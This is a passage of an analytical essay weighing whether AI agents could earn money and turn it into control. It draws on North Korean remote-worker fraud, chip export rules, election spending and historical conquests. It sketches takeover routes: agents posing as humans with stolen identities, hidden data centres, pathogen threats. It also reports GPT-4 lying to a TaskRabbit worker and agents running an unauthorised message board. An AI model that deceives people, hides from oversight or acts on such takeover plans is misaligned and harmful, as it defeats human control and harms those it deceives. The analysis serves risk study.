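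North Korea's remote workers need helpers both inside and outside the United States. After Chapman's sentencing, an FBI official trying to deter other helpers said that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". That is too strong for the scheme as a whole, because the workers also have clients in other countries. Chinese citizens lend the workers bank accounts, and The Record reports that the United States has sanctioned two Vietnamese men whom it accuses of opening accounts to receive the workers' pay.

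### How investigators find them

Investigators have learned much about the scheme from its helpers and its mistakes. In October 2023 they took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's house, and she had kept notes of which company and identity each one belonged to. Analysts at 38 North, a website about North Korea, discovered the animation work because somebody had misconfigured a North Korean server. In September 2026 US agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) credits close cooperation with private companies for that operation, which took about 187 devices out of use.

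Spotting a worker from inside one company is harder. The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable, because the workers behave in varied ways and look much like other remote staff. A company that screens too aggressively will also turn away honest applicants.

By 2026 the workers were also using AI. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that relied on AI in job interviews. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that applicants with AI tools and forged documents have expanded from technology jobs into healthcare, sales and marketing. AI probably helps them apply for jobs in fields and languages they don't know well.

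AI hasn't replaced the North Korean workers' human helpers. The cell that used AI for its interviews still needed a house in the United States for its laptops. According to the FBI, companies have become better at detecting the workers, who therefore rely on paid helpers more than they used to. Some workers now get a job and then pay a freelancer in a country such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it.

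### What would change if the workers were AI

The scheme supports the takeover argument in two ways. Hundreds of companies, some of them very large, failed for years to notice who was working for them, so an AI agent with a borrowed identity might also go unnoticed. An agent that passes for a person would also earn a human salary, even if openly sold AI work became very cheap. If it cost $15,000 a year to run, as in the earlier invented example, it would make $105,000 a year in a $120,000 job, instead of $5,000 from openly sold work. North Koreans who pass their work on to cheaper freelancers already profit from a similar gap between their salary and what the work costs them.

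The gap would last only as long as employers kept paying people for work that AI could do. The agent would also have to be good enough to keep the job, and based on Epoch AI's tests, current models probably aren't. North Korea's workers are trained programmers, and they can hire someone else when they get stuck.

The agent would also need human accomplices, at least for now. Some employers ask for fingerprints or a urine test, which software can't provide. But accomplices are a risk. Chapman received workers' wages in her own bank accounts, and a helper in that position can keep the money or go to the police. North Korea has ways of dealing with this that an AI may lack. The FBI reports that the workers have threatened violence, and that hired helpers delivered some of the threats in person.

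North Korea also gives its workers somewhere to live and work beyond the reach of American police. In 2024 one of the monitoring team's members told China about four groups of IT workers there, and China gave no sign of having done anything. Other governments have been more willing to act. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports that Argentina froze some assets connected with a suspected helper and that Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. Unlike North Korea's workers, an independent agent on rented servers has no government to protect it and no ministry to turn its wages into weapons. A government willing to do all this for the agent would probably want to control it and keep the money.

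Finally, AI agents might be easier to recognise than North Korea's workers. The FBI has difficulty identifying the workers partly because they vary so much, and thousands of copies of one model would vary less. The copies might write similar messages or make the same odd mistake at many companies, and an employer that caught one could tell others what to look for. Agents could try to vary their behaviour, but they would have to keep doing so in every job.

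### Wages compared with stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea makes more money by stealing cryptocurrency than from its remote IT workers. In 2024 its hackers took at least $1.19 billion, about a third of the country's foreign income, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The IT workers brought in between 29% and 67% as much. In 2025 the thefts came to more than $2 billion, according to a US State Department figure in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

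Some IT workers also steal, but theft accounts for little of what they earn. The monitoring team attributes nine of the 2024 thefts to them, worth a total of about $23 million, and even the low estimate of their yearly revenue is 15 times that.

Income from theft is much less regular than wages. In February 2025 hackers stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, as much as the IT workers make in roughly two to four years. The other thefts the team could confidently attribute to North Korea between January and September 2025 came to $186 million, while the IT workers would have earned at least $262 million in nine months at the 2024 rate. Over a longer period, theft and wages seem to bring in fairly similar amounts. BusinessWorld reports that UN monitors were investigating 97 suspected attacks between 2017 and 2024 worth $3.6 billion, or less than $500 million a year.

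Unlike a satisfied client, a victim of theft wants the money back. Bybit noticed its loss at once and offered rewards for help recovering the funds, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days. This did little to stop the thieves, who by September had probably converted everything they took into ordinary money with the help of brokers in several countries.

An AI that could hack as well as North Korea's best teams would raise money faster by hacking than by holding a job. A job would make more sense for an AI that was a good programmer but a mediocre hacker, or for one that needed a steady income to pay for servers. Being caught is also a bigger risk for an AI without a state behind it, since the companies that host it can shut it down. Such an AI therefore has more reason than North Korea to choose honest work, even if it pays less.

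### How many workers would it take to earn $100 billion?

Even $800 million a year is small for a government. The United States spends around a thousand times as much on its armed forces. To earn $100 billion a year, at $120,000 each, North Korea would need

$100 billion ÷ $120,000 ≈ 830,000 workers

which is at least 260 times as many as the monitoring team counted. If each worker earned $250,000, it would need 400,000, and at the UN panel's lowest figure of $63,000 it would need about 1.6 million. North Korea couldn't train that many programmers quickly, and it would have trouble hiding them.

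An AI could make the copies easily. If a hidden agent earned $120,000 and cost $15,000 to run, about 950,000 of them would make a profit of $100 billion. Their work would use less than 1% of the working hours that Li and Bye expect AI agents to be able to supply by the end of 2027.

Agents that sold their work openly would do much worse. In the earlier example each made a profit of $5,000 a year, so 20 million of them would make $100 billion if prices held. But those agents would add almost a third to the $1.3 trillion market that Upwork cites. With the same elasticity of 1.5, and if other sellers carried on as before, prices would fall by about 16% and the agents' total profit would be only $34 billion. That total would peak at about $36 billion, with 16 million agents.

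To make $100 billion, the agents would therefore have to pass as people, and they would run short of identities long before they ran short of chips. At Chapman's rate of $250,000 per identity, $100 billion in wages would take 400,000 stolen identities and nearly 6,000 operations the size of hers, even if each operation earned in one year what hers earned over several. Each would need at least one person like Chapman, and a police search of that person's house could expose dozens of agents at once.

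## What money can and cannot buy on the way to control

Premise 5 is that money can be turned into control. An AI that wanted to take over would need chips to run on, people to do what software can't, somewhere to put its machines, and governments that left it alone. Eventually it would also need enough force to stop anyone from switching it off. Anyone with a credit card can buy some of these things, but no amount of money can buy the others.

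### What $10 billion a year compares with

If a million agents each made a profit of $10,000 a year, together they would make $10 billion, more than 12 times the highest estimate of what North Korea's IT workers earn. A profit of $10,000 is twice what an agent made from openly sold work in the earlier invented example, and less than a tenth of what it made by passing as a person.

A large AI data centre costs several times as much. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about the output of a nuclear reactor, costs $50–60 billion. Elections cost less. Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion before the US elections of November 2026, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). House and Senate candidates had spent about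 $3.2 billion by late October, according to *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (USAFacts, 2026). The two figures overlap because candidates buy many of the advertisements. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates US military spending in 2024 at $997 billion.

| Item | Cost | What $10 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt AI data centre | $50–60 billion | About a fifth |
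| US political advertising, 2026 elections | Over $12 billion | About four-fifths |
| Spending by House and Senate candidates | $3.2 billion | All of it, three times over |
| US military spending, one year | $997 billion | 1% |

The agents could outspend every candidate for Congress, but they would need a century to earn what the US armed forces spend in a year.

### Renting chips

Compute is the easiest of these things to buy. In 2025 cloud companies rented out an H100, the standard Nvidia chip, for roughly $2–3 an hour. At $2.50, the agents' yearly profit would rent

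$10 billion ÷ ($2.50 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 457,000 chips

for a year, nearly as many as Epoch AI thought OpenAI had for running its models in October 2025. By Karnofsky's estimate of what a human-level copy needs, they could run about 1.1 million more copies, enough to double the group. By the higher estimate that Epoch AI also tried, they could run only about 110,000.

The agents probably couldn't get that many chips at that price. Demand still exceeds supply, and an order of this size would push the price up. A few American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own most of the supply, and a customer who wants a large block of chips usually has to sign a multi-year contract. The seller will want to know who is signing and whether they can pay. An AI could attract less attention by placing hundreds of small orders, but it would need a different name for each.

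The US government has also begun to regulate who may use American chips remotely. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, some export licences require the buyer to run strict identity checks on remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, North Korea and five other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one data centre or across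 several linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

Data centres that already supplied more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

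The rule is not about independent AIs. It doesn't cover an agent that rents chips through an American shell company, or a Chinese customer that stays below the limit. By Karnofsky's figure, 760 H100s could run about 1,800 copies of a human-level AI. But to follow the rule, data centres have to find out who owns their customers, which few had much reason to do before. Governments could later build on those checks to find AIs that rent chips.

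### Hiring people

An AI can already hire people for small jobs. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to run errands. Reece Rogers, a *Wired* reporter, offered his services there but earned nothing, and most of the jobs he found were publicity for AI start-ups.

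A larger employer would have little trouble finding staff. If the agents spent their $10 billion on wages of $50,000, they could employ 200,000 people, and most of them wouldn't need to know who they were working for. A technician can install servers for a company without meeting its owner. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 online discussion held for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes one contributor's scenario in which an AI poses as thousands of freelancers and then invests its earnings in start-ups. The founders would think they were emailing a wise human investor.

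Criminal help can also be cheap, as Christina Chapman's fee of about 1% showed. But a helper like her can betray her employer, and people who install servers for a salary won't necessarily defend them against the police. A hostile AI could reduce these risks by giving each person a small, innocent-looking part of the job. That gets harder as the plan gets closer to using force, because some of the jobs then involve carrying weapons.

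### Land, electricity and factories

A company can buy land and put up a building almost anywhere, but electricity is harder to get. A gigawatt data centre needs permission from local authorities, a connection to the grid and often its own power plant, and local residents may object to all three. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), even though the companies behind such projects are among the richest in the world.

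Making chips would be harder still. An advanced chip factory costs $20 billion or more, takes years to build and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. ASML needs a government licence to export its best machines. An AI would be far better off renting chips or buying them second-hand.

Many factories make parts to order for customers they know only by email. An AI with a company's name and a deposit could therefore buy motors, batteries and circuit boards, perhaps enough for many robots. Weapons would probably be harder to buy, because most countries license both the makers and the buyers.

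### Political influence

American elections provide the best records of what political money achieves. In a 2003 paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies gave so little if donations could buy laws. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If that $3 billion had bought influence over federal spending, it would have been a bargain, and companies would have given far more.

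Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 earlier studies of donations and votes in Congress. Only about one in four supported the claim that donations buy votes. The others found no clear effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. Donors such as banks give to politicians who already agree with them, so donations and votes go together even if the money changes nothing. When Ansolabehere and colleagues allowed for each politician's own views, voters and party, little relationship remained. They concluded that most donors are individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

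The paper predates the super PAC, a type of campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. It is also about votes, whereas a donor may want something less visible, such as a helpful clause in a long bill. Still, the paper is a reason not to assume that a donor with enough money can get any law it wants.

The AI industry used super PACs on a large scale in 2026. One network, Leading the Future, launched with about $100 million and wanted light regulation under a single set of national rules. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

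More than a quarter of that was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not defeat his policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

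After that the networks became more cautious. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", also lost.

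The cryptocurrency industry spent about twice as much and did little better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of them. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners.

These groups can still claim high success rates. Fairshake, the main crypto network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spends relatively small amounts on candidates who would win anyway, which rewards its allies and improves its record.

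The results don't prove that the money had no effect. Republicans did badly in general that night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Some of the losing candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. The two AI networks also partly cancelled each other out. White points out that much of the crypto industry's power over Congress comes from politicians' fear of it, which can influence a vote before the industry spends any money. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The industry spent $64 million to keep him out in 2026, but he won, so the fear has presumably faded.

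A million agents with $10 billion could spend more than 120 times as much as the AI super PACs did. Nobody has tried this, so we can't tell from the midterms what it would achieve. But people would notice spending on that scale, and voters who dislike money from AI companies would probably dislike money from an AI even more. Quiet spending on lobbyists and lawyers might help an AI more, especially if it only needed regulators to leave its servers alone.

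### Wealth that depends on other people

Money is a claim that other people have to honour. A bank balance is a bank's promise to pay, a share in a company is worth something because courts enforce shareholders' rights, and a landowner relies on the police to remove trespassers. A government that is determined enough can end all of these claims, and several very rich owners have lost property this way.

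Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and the main shareholder of Yukos, which produced about a fifth of the country's oil. He also funded opposition parties. In October 2003 armed officers arrested him on his plane. The government then claimed more than $27 billion in unpaid taxes, froze the company's assets and auctioned its biggest oil-producing subsidiary to a little-known firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought a few days later. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

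Jack Ma, who founded the Chinese technology company Alibaba and controlled the payments company Ant Group, lost less. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped Ant's share sale, which would have raised at least $34 billion and been the largest in history. Ma almost disappeared from public life for several months. He is still very rich, but his wealth didn't let him keep control of Ant, which he gave up in 2023.

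Even a government can lose access to its money this way. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Institutions in those countries held the money, so the governments only had to forbid them to carry out Russia's instructions. The freeze didn't end the war, because Russia still had its army, its oil and its arms factories. An AI with only money would be in a much weaker position.

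These owners were all easy to identify. A hidden agent with savings in bitcoin would be safer because nobody can freeze them, but only until it spent the bitcoin on servers or land, which police can find and seize.

Running a company would give an AI some control over people as well as money. One contributor to the 2014 discussion suggested that an AI might secretly run a business as successful as Google, or an arms manufacturer. Another questioned how much an AI chief executive would control, arguing that it could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and order them to make nerve gas. A third thought an AI could buy up robot makers without giving a reason, because journalists would invent one.

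The same critic also observed that the US government spent more in a year than the ten largest companies were worth together, but by the end of 2025 the ten largest were worth more than $20 trillion, about three times the federal government's yearly spending. The nerve-gas argument holds up better, since a company's employees don't become more willing to commit crimes when its share price rises. The robot makers are more worrying, because it is legal to buy a company that makes robots.

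### Private armies and the East India Company

Money can sometimes hire soldiers, but rarely enough of them to defeat a government. In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British officer with private backers, hired mercenaries to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich country. Their plane landed in Zimbabwe to collect weapons, and the police there arrested Mann and about 70 others. Mann had enough money for a coup in a country that small, but he couldn't stop another government from learning about the plot.

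The East India Company is a much stronger case for premise 5. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in spices, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India. In *The Anarchy* (2019), the historian William Dalrymple writes that its private army had grown to about 200,000 men, twice the size of the British army. The company used money it earned through trade to build an army, and used the army to take over territory with a far larger population than Britain's.

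Trade paid for only part of this. In 1757, at the Battle of Plassey, the Company had about 3,000 soldiers against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. It won because one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who wanted the ruler gone, supported the plot. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. From then on, Indian taxpayers paid for most of the army that conquered the rest.

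An AI that followed the same path would need its earnings only for the first step. Each conquest would then help pay for the next, so the limits on profit from bookkeeping or translation would no longer matter. But the Company lost an earlier war against a stronger opponent, the Mughal Empire, which it attacked in 1686 while the emperor Aurangzeb was still powerful. The Company's envoys had to beg his pardon, and it paid a large fine. It succeeded 70 years later largely because the empire had broken up into states that fought one another.

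Today's governments are divided too, and an AI could take advantage of that. The November chip rule exists because the United States wants to keep compute from Chinese companies. A government that needs compute or technical talent might shelter an AI that offered it either. An AI could meet this condition more easily than the others that helped the Company.

The Company also benefited from distance. An Indian ruler could capture its trading posts, as the ruler of Bengal did in Calcutta in 1756, but he couldn't reach its headquarters or shipyards in England. An AI has no equally safe home, because the police can reach its servers wherever they are. Spreading copies across several countries would give it some protection from any one government. It might also act faster than officials could respond, as the Company's men in India could start a war months before London heard of it.

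Local people did most of the East India Company's fighting and lent it much of its money. Its Indian soldiers, the sepoys, joined partly because it paid them regularly, which many Indian rulers did not. People might fight for an AI for the same reason. An AI with a steady income could pay them on time, and it could probably borrow through a company it controlled. But a paid army can turn on its employer. Many of the sepoys rebelled in 1857, and the Company needed British troops to survive. An AI could avoid this danger if it could get enough robots.

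The last condition was the support of a state. The Company had a royal charter that gave it a monopoly, and the Royal Navy helped it fight. When it nearly went bankrupt in 1772, the government lent it £1.4 million. In 1773 Parliament made supervision a condition of the loan, and after the rebellion it took over the Company's army and territories. An independent agent that found a government to protect it would also have to accept that government's terms. A company that owns its AIs already has legal standing and may get political support, so it resembles the East India Company more closely than an independent agent does.

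### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, describes three small expeditions that needed much less money. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, commanding a few ships and at most a few thousand Portuguese, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 and gained control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

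Kokotajlo argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque made their conquests without an overwhelming advantage. They had somewhat better weapons and ships, had more experience of this kind of conquest than the people they attacked, and were good at exploiting local quarrels. He concludes that an AI could take over with a modest lead in technology and strategy, without first becoming richer or stronger than the rest of the world.

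Critics of the comparison say it gives a few Europeans too much credit for the conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor along with a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably also killed an Inca emperor, whose death set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Cortés had tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other states that hated the Aztecs. The historian Matthew Restall had already argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that these allies did most of the fighting.

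Albuquerque is the best counterexample to the point about disease, because the people he fought were not especially vulnerable to European illnesses. But he captured ports and sea routes, while the large inland states stayed independent. His victories are good evidence that a small group can control something valuable, but not that it can control everyone.

Kokotajlo's argument already includes the use of local divisions, so the Spanish reliance on allies against the Aztecs is a weaker objection to it than it first seems. The Tlaxcalans helped the Spanish because they expected to gain from the Aztecs' defeat, but they ended up under Spanish rule as well. Governments or companies that helped an AI against their rivals could make the same mistake.

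A more serious problem is that all three examples are successes, and a fair test would count failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of his party survived. Three conquests in about 25 years are still too many to dismiss as luck, but they don't show how likely an attempt is to succeed.

None of the three needed much money. Cortés paid for his expedition with his savings and with loans from merchants, and it cost a tiny fraction of what the Aztec empire was worth. If these are good precedents, a hostile AI may not need $10 billion. But its success would then depend mainly on its weapons, its allies and its opponents' mistakes, and more money might add little.

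### Buying only a foothold

Karnofsky's argument also works if the AIs have only a fairly small sum. In his Cold Takes essay, he writes that "a relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" could be enough for the AIs' headquarters. They would need money only for that property and would rely on their own abilities for everything else.

The property itself would be affordable. A thousand H100s with servers, cabling and a building might cost about $40 million. A million agents making $10,000 a year each would earn that in a day and a half. By Karnofsky's figure, the chips could run about 2,400 copies of a human-level AI. The site would need around 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand homes, and could easily pass for an ordinary small data centre.

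A population of a million AIs would be much harder to hide. It would need more than 400,000 H100s and close to 600 megawatts, enough for a large city. Even underground, the AIs would need power lines and a way to get rid of the heat. If chips and models together became ten times more efficient, the demand would fall to about 60 megawatts, which many commercial data centres already use.

However, no seller can make a headquarters safe from shutdown. Almost all land belongs to some country, whose police can enter a building no matter what its owner paid for it. A headquarters is safe only while nobody knows what it is, a government protects it, or the AIs inside can threaten anyone who comes near. Only the threat, which requires a weapon, would make the AIs independent of people.

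A contributor to the 2014 discussion proposed that an AI could hide deadly pathogens around the world and demand obedience, on the principle from the novel *Dune* that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. Another contributor answered a related proposal about hacking by citing Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Breaking the centrifuges didn't let Stuxnet's makers use them to build bombs. The threat of a pandemic might keep the police away from a data centre for a while, but it wouldn't repair the power grid or make people work. It would also give every government a reason to find a way round it. An AI would need working robots, factories and power stations before it could do without human cooperation, and a few thousand copies in a warehouse would be far from having them.

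So the foothold argument makes the financial part of premise 5 easier to satisfy. Most of the difficulty remains, because the AIs still have to develop weapons or break into well-defended systems. An AI that could do those things might also be able to steal its first servers, and then it wouldn't need to earn anything.

### Institutions and other AIs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a very capable AI doesn't automatically gain power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that humans have this power mainly because of their technology and institutions, since our brains are much the same as they were thousands of years ago. People have to give an AI access to bank accounts and machines and the authority to make decisions, and they can limit both to what the job requires.

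Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and regulators to keep that access limited. An AI would have to do well on minor tasks before anybody trusted it with important ones. Its owners could monitor it, audit its work and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. Defenders would also use models similar to a hacker's AI to find and fix weaknesses before it could exploit them.

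Their argument applies to wealth as well as ability. A rich agent still needs a bank, a landlord, a power company and a chip supplier, and each can refuse to deal with it. The confiscation cases support this, and so do the midterms, in which some of the world's richest companies and investors couldn't get the candidates they wanted.

Karnofsky's patient AI is a problem for this view, because it would pass every test on minor tasks and gain more access each time. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. Detection isn't always quick, since OpenAI's agents ran their unauthorised message board for six days in July 2026. But people did discover it, and a takeover would require the AIs to stay hidden for far longer.

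The two sides also disagree about who the other AIs would help. Karnofsky fears that they might join forces against people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor assume that most AIs will keep working for whoever runs them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a group of agents with $10 billion a year would be one fairly small competitor among many, and the owners of the others would have strong reasons to stop it.

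Institutions can be slow to act against a company, though, when the people in charge are making money from it. Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale within ten days of Jack Ma's speech, but the British Parliament began supervising the East India Company in 1773 and didn't take over its territories until 1858. Many members of Parliament had owned shares in the Company, and some had bought their seats with fortunes they had made in India.

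## When the earnings belong to companies and governments

Nearly all the money that AI agents earn belongs to companies. A bookkeeping firm that uses an agent pays an AI developer to use its model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, now collect billions of dollars in such payments every month.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple that of a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion. OpenAI thus spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 the quarter before.

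Anthropic earned more and lost much less:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

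OpenAI's losses will probably continue for some time. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expects to spend more cash than it brings in, by $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

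Some of this revenue has little to do with white-collar work, since people also pay for ChatGPT to plan holidays or help with homework. But this revenue leaves out whatever the bookkeeping firm and millions of other businesses earn by using the models.

### How much goes on compute

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and $1.7 billion on staff. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of its revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Dina (2026) explains in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic bought about half of this compute under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

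In 2025, Anthropic spent more on compute than it received in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion. The estimate relies on projections from late in the year, so the final figures may differ a little.

These figures suggest that premise 2 already holds for Anthropic. Running the models cost about 60 cents for each dollar that customers paid, and the loss came from developing the next models. Anthropic also has an advantage over an agent that sells finished work, because it generally charges by the token. A customer whose agent designs a bad engagement ring still pays Anthropic for the attempt, while an agent selling the ring design on Upwork would bear that cost itself.

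A developer could in theory stop training new models and live on the profit from its existing ones, but not for long, because customers would move to a rival's better model.

Anthropic has promised to spend more than it currently earns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. The company's run-rate revenue, which projects its recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic would still owe the money if its customers left. They have made no matching promise and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

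### Why this money is more likely to bring power

A million independent agents making $10,000 each would make $10 billion a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than two months. The comparison favors Anthropic because the agents' $10 billion is profit, but a company can spend heavily without making a profit as long as investors believe in it. Unlike an independent agent, it can also sell shares in itself. When Anthropic went public in November, it raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or more than $100 billion, according to Dina. Even the lower figure equals about eight years of the agents' profit.

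Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That would pay for two or three one-gigawatt data centres at Jensen Huang's price of $50–60 billion each.

A company also easily satisfies premise 3, and it can avoid price competition as long as its model is better than its rivals'. When competition does make AI work cheap, the low prices keep an independent agent poor but let anyone with a lot of capital, such as a rich company, buy more of that work.

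Tom Davidson has described two ways a country or a small group of people could use AI to gain control. Other writers expect people to lose control gradually without anyone planning it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries both grow at that rate, the larger one keeps the same relative lead.

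Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can't buy more people when it gets richer, but it could build more AIs and robots. They would produce more, which would pay for still more of them, and growth would keep getting faster. He represents this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

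Suppose one country has 60% of world output and the others, trading together, have 40%. If k is 0.001, the country initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The others never get poorer, and after 16.5 years they are almost three times as rich, but the leader is 100 times as rich. The formula gives infinite output shortly afterwards, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth until something like land or energy runs short. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

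The leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about 25%, and if the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could change that, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, so the comparison works only for the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is now about one to three, and raising it to eight to three would give the United States about 73% of world output. But Britain started from a much smaller share, which could grow eightfold without displacing most of the world's production.

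The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so a group of countries could do this sooner than one country could.

Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Computer chips, for example, depend on specialists in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would make up the loss in less than two years.

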